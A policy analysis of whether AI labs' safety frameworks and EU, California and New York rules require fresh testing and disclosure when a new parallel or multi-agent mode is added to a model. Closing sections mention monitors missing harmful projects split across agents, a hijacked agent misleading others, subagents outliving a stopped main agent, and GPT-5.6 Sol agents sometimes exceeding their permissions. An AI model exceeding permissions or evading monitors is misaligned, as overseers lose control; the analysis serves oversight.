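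## What do company frameworks and laws require for a new mode?

A developer that adds an extended mode to a model already on sale has usually tested that model and published a system card for it. It may not have to do either again, because most of the rules apply to models, and a new mode can leave the model unchanged.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the company's High and Critical thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 version to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

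A deployment falls under the framework, whether it is new or an update, if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and OpenAI hasn't already documented safeguards for the resulting risks. A deployment can be new even if the weights are old, so the rule is wide enough to include a mode. Two of OpenAI's four examples come close to describing one:

- an agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier"
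- a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as a major new feature, that makes the earlier capability or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable"

The first example could cover a team of agents, such as GPT-5.6's ultra setting, and the second could cover a parallel mode. Neither example specifies how large the change must be. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, decides doubtful cases.

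A third example, incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", fits extended modes poorly. Developers build these modes to raise scores, so a large gain would seldom be unexpected. But the examples only illustrate the general rule, which requires testing if the mode could plausibly cross a threshold. OpenAI therefore has to estimate what the mode can do before it knows whether it must test it.

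The framework has stricter requirements for how to test. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything an attacker could extract from a model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best available supporting software. On a plain reading, this includes any Pro setting that OpenAI sells at launch. Yet four months after adopting this wording, OpenAI relied on standard results as "strong proxies" for most of GPT-5 Pro's risks, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. OpenAI could reply that the evaluations only have to "approximate" full capability and that its standard tests did so, which is the fourth premise of the proxy argument.

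OpenAI's promise to publish test results is weaker than its promise to test. The company commits to releasing the scope and results of its testing for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define, and it may summarise or redact what it releases. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro came out without system cards of their own, so OpenAI presumably thought the framework didn't require them.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

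Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment against the company's capability levels before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, Google decides whether it has made a "substantial modification" that calls for another assessment. A modification counts as substantial only if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

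An extended mode could easily meet the first condition, and would meet the second if the standard mode was already near a critical level. But Google may not check the mode, because it tests new checkpoints for changes in capability "upon the completion of a post-training run", meaning a round of training that follows the main one. It uses general benchmarks and sometimes short versions of the dangerous-capability tests. A mode that only adds parallel attempts and a selector involves no post-training run, so nothing in the schedule prompts a check. Google's glossary describes this timing as typical, so the company can still check at other times.

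Google also doesn't specify whether a mode counts as a separate "version" when it uses the same weights at a different setting. It promises additional testing for new versions, and it treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. In February 2026, Google took the position that its Deep Think upgrade triggered no requirement under the previous edition of its framework.

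Google's framework says that when Google first tests a model, it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. If Google applied these generously at launch, the results would already cover many later modes. But the framework sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so a reader can't tell whether Google tested with one attempt or a thousand.

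One of Google's thresholds can account for a mode that no test included. A model reaches the first critical level for machine-learning research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google can judge this partly from its own rate of progress. If its researchers use a parallel mode, that rate will reflect its effect. However, this evidence arrives only after the acceleration has begun.

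Google does not promise in its framework to publish results for a new mode. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, which is a much higher threshold than a material gain in capability.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026, commits it to publishing its main reports, called Risk Reports, every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic notes that these reports, unlike system cards, will not accompany every new model.

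Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A new mode might not trigger an analysis, either because Anthropic doesn't count it as a model or because Anthropic compares it with every model it has analysed rather than with the standard mode of the same model. A parallel mode could therefore make a mid-range model far more capable without triggering an analysis, if Anthropic had already analysed a stronger model. That makes sense for capability, since the earlier analysis considered an equally capable system, but the mid-range model may have weaker safeguards.

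The thresholds are broader than the reporting rule. They refer to "AI systems", and for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommended standard for the industry concerns what people could do through "product surfaces", which include a parallel mode. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it. A new mode that invalidated the safety argument would therefore fall short of Anthropic's stated aim but would not necessarily break a commitment.

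### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (harms on a very large scale). Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models and "not AI systems". On its own, that wording would seem to exclude changes to the software around a model.

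The same passage closes much of this gap. Signatories recognise that their assessments should cover "the computing resources available at inference", as far as they can reasonably foresee them, along with the system's design and any software built around the model. A parallel mode can change all three. The chapter's elicitation rules have a similar effect, because they require evaluators to match both what likely misusers could draw out of a model and how the provider expects people to use it. A provider that already plans to sell a parallel mode therefore has good reason to test for it before the standard model goes on sale.

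Each signatory records its assessment in a Model Report and sends it to the EU's AI Office. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and another before updating the report. Between these assessments, they run lighter tests at suitable trigger points.

OpenAI applies these duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It commits to updating a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and a change in "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. A parallel mode on unchanged weights fits the second example better. OpenAI doesn't state that it will finish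 the update before the change reaches customers.

As a backstop, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. This check may rarely cover a new mode, because a model could drop out of the "most capable" group before its first six-month check. From GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI released five leading models, each within three months of the last.

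OpenAI's wording makes the lighter tests optional. The company says it "may from time to time" run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed.

The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can then request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. If a developer adds a powerful new mode to one of those older models, the Commission may have to decide whether the later deadline also covers the mode.

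### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in a published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must also follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

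This makes the wording of each company's framework legally important. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, yet the phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in it. In it, OpenAI promises to update a Model Report when the basis for accepting the model's risks has weakened, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". This limit may make little difference in practice, because OpenAI also sells its main models in Europe and treats the European and Californian reports as the same kind of document. But a Californian reader can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would consider a Pro mode a substantial modification.

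OpenAI's strongest commitment on extended modes, to test at the highest-capability settings, is also missing from its governance framework, the document that California can enforce. It appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The governance framework does keep the acknowledgment that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on capability.

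Google's test for a "substantial modification" uses almost the same words as the Californian statute and is probably meant to satisfy it. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document, so the *Responsible Scaling Policy* alone doesn't establish how the company interprets the phrase.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. They agreed the act would take effect on January 1, 2027, so developers launching a mode in 2026 didn't yet have to comply.

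### Why rules based on training compute miss these modes

The AI Act and SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is 10^26, which includes any later fine-tuning. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the AI Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and drafters of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Lawmakers chose training compute because developers know it before release and it has tracked capability fairly well. Neither total includes the computation a model uses to answer questions.

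Counting the compute used to generate answers would hardly help, because each answer uses so little. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. With 100 billion active parameters, a mode that makes 16 attempts of 50,000 tokens each would use about 1.6 × 10^17 operations per answer. It would take about 60 million such answers to reach the European threshold, but even one could be much better than the standard mode's answer.

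Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the effect of inference scaling on regulation depends on where developers use the additional computation. If they use it mainly to answer customers, the weights alone determine less of what a system can do. Open-weight models and the theft of closed ones would then become somewhat less important, because whoever holds the weights still has to pay to run them at full strength. The first human-level systems would also have less impact, presumably because they would cost so much to run. In an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that inference scaling would also undermine training-compute thresholds.

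Developers could instead use the computation during training, by having a compute-intensive mode produce good solutions and training the next model to reach them directly. The gain would then be in the weights, where a rule about training or new checkpoints is more likely to cover it. A capability that first appears in an extended mode could therefore fall outside such a rule for months, until the next standard model has it too.

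Training thresholds still have some value. *Beyond Training* (2026), which calls current compute governance "a governance of training", finds that recent work would keep them as a first screen but not as the whole system. The screen works for OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are large enough for the law to cover. Their extended modes raise the separate problem of what triggers a new duty to test once a model is covered. The screen is more likely to fail for a smaller company that builds a strong parallel mode on a model trained below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but it would first have to identify it.

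### A parallel mode launched three months later

Suppose a developer releases its strongest model on September 1, 2026, after testing it only in standard mode. On one set of biology tests, the model scores just below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. On December 1, the developer launches a parallel mode that uses the same weights but makes 16 attempts at each question and uses a selector to choose the answer. The table shows the likely result under OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's frameworks and under each law.

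| Rules | New evaluation? | New report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, because the mode could plausibly cross the threshold | Only if OpenAI considers the launch a "major" deployment |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes in substance, but no scheduled check would reveal the need | None promised |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the mode counts as a "significantly more capable" model | An immediate analysis on the same condition; otherwise the next Risk Report |
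| EU code of practice | Yes, if the likely gain undermines the earlier case for acceptable risk | Yes, to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework requires | Probably not, since the developer hasn't modified the model itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |

The code of practice most clearly requires assessing a new mode, because it lists inference compute as something to assess. California's requirement is the most open to dispute. A regulator could argue that customers are getting a substantially different product, but the statute refers to a modified version of a model, and adding a mode selector without changing the weights doesn't fit that description well.

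Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report might not cover a new mode until seven months after customers get it. Suppose the mode launches on December 1, 2026, and Anthropic's last Risk Report came out on September 1. Anthropic could publish the next report on December 30 with a coverage date of November 30, one day before the launch. The report after that might not appear until the end of June 2027. Anthropic could cover the mode sooner, but the policy wouldn't require it to unless Anthropic considered the mode a new model.

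Small changes to the case alter these results. If the September score had been far below the threshold, the mode would probably trigger no requirements under OpenAI's, Google's or the EU's rules, even if it doubled the score. That is sensible if the developer has good evidence that the margin is wide enough.

If the developer had given the weights even a short round of post-training for the new mode, it would find it much harder to argue that no new assessment was needed than it would with the parallel version. Google's routine check would apply, the change would match OpenAI's first example of a reason to update a Model Report, and "modified" would be a natural description under California law. This would be true even if the two versions had exactly the same score on the biology tests.

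Suppose instead that the mode is no more capable but refuses fewer harmful requests, because its selector tends to choose full answers. Google's test requires an increase in capability or performance, so it wouldn't apply, and neither would Anthropic's trigger for an extra analysis. OpenAI's framework might still apply if the mode could plausibly reach a threshold and the existing safeguards report for that threshold no longer held. The EU code would apply if the weaker refusals materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. But the developer would first have to discover the change, and it probably wouldn't if it tested its extended modes only for capability.

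## What should a release policy say about untested variants?

Company frameworks and laws largely let developers decide whether a new mode needs its own tests. A developer can decide at each launch, when the product is ready and customers are waiting, or adopt a rule in advance. It can choose from five main rules and combine them.

### Test every configuration on sale

A developer that tests every configuration it sells never has to infer one setting's results from another's. It would notice if a mode refused less at medium effort than at the lowest or highest effort, or if a selector tended to pick dangerous answers.

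Google DeepMind came closest to this when it ran a full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and gave it its own card. But that was one extended mode, and GPT-5.6 Sol has twelve combinations of effort level and pro mode, not counting different numbers of agents. In the worked budget above, testing three risk areas cost about $25,000 for a standard setting and $404,000 for an extended one. If effort level did not affect these costs, testing all twelve combinations would cost about $2.6 million. The agent tasks for the six pro settings would take 225 days with ten runs at a time.

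Testing more settings also produces more false alarms. If each of twelve settings has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. The developer would have to rerun any test that gave a surprising result before acting on it. Even then, its tests wouldn't cover software that customers build around the model.

### Test the strongest configuration

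Under this rule, the developer runs its dangerous-capability tests on the strongest mode and applies reassuring results to the weaker ones. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, recommends running these tests at the largest inference budget available to customers. Otherwise the results no longer apply to the product once the developer sells a larger budget, which the paper calls "evaluation staleness". Brown proposes updating preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. OpenAI's August rule and Google's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode are partial examples.

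The developer first has to identify its strongest configuration. If it sells parallel attempts or teams of agents, one of those will be stronger than maximum effort alone. The strongest system overall can still be weaker at a particular skill. In OpenAI's August tests, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 16 trials of a firewall scenario that GPT-5.5 had passed. A developer can guard against this by also testing the standard mode and using the higher score in each area. In the worked budget, that would add only 6% to the cost of testing the extended mode.

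This rule works best at launch, because a developer that adds a stronger mode later has to test again. The rule also covers only capability, since a stronger mode's refusals don't reliably predict a weaker mode's.

### Declare a tested range

A developer could instead publish the range it has tested and sell nothing outside it. That range might cover one checkpoint at any effort level, with up to 200,000 reasoning tokens per answer, 16 parallel attempts and four agents, plus a browser and a Python interpreter. The developer would have to run more tests before raising any of these limits.

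Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for a single call to the model. Signed specifications of the developer interface and detailed logs would let auditors check the declaration. A promise not to sell reasoning budgets beyond the tested range would go further, but OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's frameworks don't include one.

Such a promise would have required Google to run new tests before releasing the February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think, regardless of what its own framework required, because the upgrade ran on a new model. Google had reported that the December version scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, little more than half the upgrade's score.

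An agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, so the declaration needs a limit per task as well as per call. Even then, the declared range can't control everything customers build from what the developer sells. A customer could, for example, write a program that calls the model a thousand times and picks the best answer.

Companies already have much of the technology to enforce such limits. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use models, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that users have no more than moderate skill. A determined user might spread requests over many accounts. Nobody can enforce a limit on models with public weights, so Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the model card instead.

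### Use the standard mode as a proxy unless a trigger is met

OpenAI followed an informal version of this rule with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. This saves money on low-risk releases, but OpenAI published no levels at which it would test a Pro mode separately.

Other versions of the rule also depend on undefined terms. Mowshowitz would require separate tests if the developer's software were "appreciably superior" to what outsiders already had. The EU's code of practice, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies its full risk process before a "significant update". A release policy can define such terms with numerical thresholds. For each threshold suggested below, there is a published case that would have met it.

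| Trigger | Suggested level | A case that would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on ordinary benchmarks | 10 points, or a quarter of the remaining failures, on any benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gained 13.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam |
| Closeness to a threshold | Within 15 points, or three-quarters of the way from the baseline to the threshold | GPT-6 Astra was 77% of the way on the virus-shell test |
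| Further training | Any change to the weights, or a separately trained selector | Google trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think further |
| New tools | Any type of tool missing from the tests | A Python interpreter added 12.8 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on BenchCAD |
| More computation | More attempts or agents than the tests allowed, or ten times the tokens | OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 four agents in its ultra setting |

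The tenfold level has some support. Ord cites a 2023 estimate that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times the compute in the main training run. Few developers would rely on an earlier model's safety tests to release one trained with that much more compute.

When a variant meets a trigger, the developer can compare the two modes on a few hard tasks in each risk area before deciding whether to run a full evaluation. In the worked budget, running 30 agent tasks three times in each mode would cost about $23,000 per area. If the two modes' results differed on about a fifth of the paired runs, purely by chance, the margin of error would be about ±9 points.

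The developer would run a full evaluation if the standard score, plus the measured gain and the margin, reached the threshold. Suppose the standard mode scores 40%, the margin is 9 points and the threshold is 60%. A measured gain of 6 points gives 55%, so the standard result can still serve as a proxy. A gain of 12 points gives 61%, so the developer runs the full evaluation. If the standard score is already within 9 points of the threshold, the developer should skip the comparison and run the full evaluation, because even a measured gain of zero couldn't rule out reaching the threshold.

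If a developer tests thoroughly at launch, its later modes will meet fewer triggers. For example, if the original tests allowed 16 attempts, a 16-attempt mode wouldn't meet the computation trigger. But all five triggers concern capability, so every new mode also needs a short comparison of behaviour, using borderline requests and, for agents, tasks with limited permissions.

### Release to a limited group while testing continues

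In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro immediately but gave Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. OpenAI tested deep research, a product that browses the web to answer complex questions, before launching it to Pro subscribers in 2025, and did more human and automated testing before widening access. Google also restricted access to the gold-medal version of Deep Think.

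How much protection this offers depends on who is in the group. Safety testers look for faults, and a developer can check the identities of selected researchers. A subscription excludes only people who can't or won't pay, and Google's cost $250 a month when Gemini 3 Deep Think came out. One month's subscription might be enough for someone seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon because, as Ord points out, such a person may need high performance on only a few tasks.

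Limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but it can't rule out rare ones. If 1,000 people make 20 requests each without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700. At a million requests a day, that would be about 150 incidents daily. The policy should therefore keep access limited until the developer has finished its tests and published the results.

A developer's own staff are usually the first limited group to use a new model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios. If he is right, isolation and monitoring have to begin before any outside release.

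### Who decides and who checks

The team launching a mode shouldn't decide whether it meets a trigger. A safety officer outside that team could write a short record of the measured value for each trigger and the resulting decision. Any exception would need approval from the company's safety committee or board, and the system card would list the exception.

Setting the levels in advance matters more than which committee applies them. Google may have been right that its Deep Think upgrade didn't trigger its framework, but outsiders had no published level to check the claim against.

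Outside checking is still mostly an aspiration. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies and reports that the three it compares say they intend to explore accountability measures, such as oversight by third parties or boards. A release policy could go further and commit the developer to giving outside testers access whenever a mode meets a trigger.

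Those testers wouldn't need to repeat every test. They could check the trigger record, the paired results and the tokens used per answer, then rerun a sample of the tests on the released product. The rerun is necessary because a dishonest company could falsify the record. *Beyond Training* treats the company running a model as a possible adversary that might lie about which model it is serving.

### The minimum disclosure

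When a system card doesn't cover a mode, as with GPT-5.4 Pro, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests or kept the results private. A developer can avoid this without running a single extra test, by stating:

- which variants it sells, and which of them it tested in each risk area
- why it skipped any tests
- which results stand in for the missing ones, and the checkpoint, effort level, token limit, number of attempts and tools behind them
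- how close the nearest result came to a threshold, and what would trigger a new test
- which tests are still running, and when it will publish them

The number of attempts can differ by test area even within one company. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI often reported a single attempt on self-improvement tests but allowed 12 on hacking challenges. One general sentence about "parallel attempts" would hide that difference.

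OpenAI made a good disclosure of this kind in August 2026 when it skipped the virus-shell test, because it gave its reason and the earlier score it used in place of a new one. Its disclosure about self-improvement was less informative because it didn't name the evaluations it relied on, so readers couldn't judge the comparison.

For a mode with no tests in one area, an adequate notice could be this short:

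> The company did not run its biology tests on the parallel mode, which uses the same weights as the standard mode. Instead, it relies on the standard mode's results at maximum effort, counting the best of 16 attempts. The result closest to the 70% threshold was 41%. The company will test the parallel mode if it gives that mode more attempts, tools or training.

The notice has to appear on the day of release. Fortune (2025) reported that on April 2, 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, Google described its report on the model as "forthcoming." A week later, according to Fortune, Google still hadn't published a model card. OpenAI's card for deep research also came weeks after the product. A new mode doesn't need a new document, since Google DeepMind already allows for updating its cards with new evaluations.

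### Delay, cost and other objections

Developers can delay the extended mode for testing and still release the standard model on schedule. In mid-November 2025, Google said that Gemini 3 Deep Think needed "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers". It released the mode on December 4, a little over two weeks later, while customers were already using Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can still fairly object to the delay, which could hurt them more if a competitor launched a similar mode first. Starting tests early, on an imitation of the unfinished mode, would shorten the delay.

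Starting with a small comparison also reduces the cost. In the worked budget, comparisons in three areas would cost about $68,000, instead of $404,000 for the full evaluations. A small comparison doesn't help if the standard mode already solves nearly every task, because it then can't show a gain. Writing harder tasks can cost more than running them. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with ten of them could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran a model on it. Developers could split that expense, but a small company might still not be able to afford its share.

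If a developer already assumes that a model is highly capable, another capability test may add little safety unless the model is close to the next threshold. But developers design safeguards for a particular product, and a capability rating of High doesn't show whether a classifier built for one conversation will work on a team of agents.

A further objection is that outsiders can build their own software around the standard model, whatever the developer tests. A developer can safely skip some later tests if it tested the standard model at launch with many attempts and strong software, but otherwise it can't use this objection to avoid testing both modes. Mowshowitz also describes current safety cases as layers of imperfect barriers that depend partly on obscurity, and a ready-made mode weakens one of those layers.

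### Three invented releases

The table applies the five rules to three imaginary products. In each case, the developer has already tested the standard mode with one attempt per task.

| Rule | New effort setting, far below every threshold | Parallel mode, just below one threshold | Multi-agent mode, already above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | Full tests | Full tests | Full tests of each team size |
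| Test the strongest | Full capability tests | Full capability tests | Full capability tests of the largest team |
| Declare a range | No release until tests cover the higher limit | No release until tests cover the extra attempts | No release until tests cover the extra agents |
| Proxy with triggers | Release with a notice | Full evaluation near the threshold, comparisons elsewhere | Comparisons against the next threshold |
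| Limited release | Little benefit | Selected researchers during the evaluation | Selected organisations during behaviour tests |

The model's result closest to a threshold is 20%, and that threshold is 70%. The new effort setting uses three times as many tokens as the highest one tested, with the same weights and tools. It raises the score on an ordinary benchmark from 60% to 64%, cutting failures by a tenth.

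No trigger applies, so the proxy rule is the best choice. Full tests would cost about $76,000, and even a 20-point gain would leave the model 30 points below the threshold. If the setting is for agents, the developer should spend some of that money checking whether the agents exceed their permissions, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did.

The standard mode scores 54% on a biology test with a threshold of 60%. The new parallel mode makes 16 attempts and uses a selector to choose the answer. Because the 6-point gap between the standard mode's score and the threshold is smaller than the comparison's margin of error, the developer should go straight to a full biology evaluation. In the worked budget, this would cost about $135,000 and take 12.5 days with ten runs at a time. Selected researchers could use the mode in the meantime.

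If the mode scored 62%, the developer would add the stronger safeguards before a wider release, and a score of 58% would be close enough to justify them too. The developer could also skip the evaluation and add the safeguards immediately, much as OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High with or without parallel computing. Some legitimate researchers would then face needless refusals, and nobody would know how far the mode was from the next threshold. The developer would also have to check whether the selector favoured harmful answers over refusals.

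The developer already treats the model as High in biology and cybersecurity, and the model's scores are far below the Critical thresholds. For the multi-agent mode, a small comparison in each area should be enough to check that the extra agents don't bring the model close to Critical. Most of the testing should focus on behaviour and safeguards.

A classifier that reads each agent's messages separately might miss a harmful project because each part looks harmless on its own. Caparelli Piochi warns that developers don't systematically keep reasoning that is spread across calls, copies of a model and tool outputs. The developer should log each job as a whole and test whether its monitors can recognise a harmful project from that log. It should also test whether one hijacked agent can mislead the others, and whether stopping the main agent stops its subagents. Until it finishes these tests,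 the developer could limit the mode to organisations it has vetted and give each team only the permissions its task requires.
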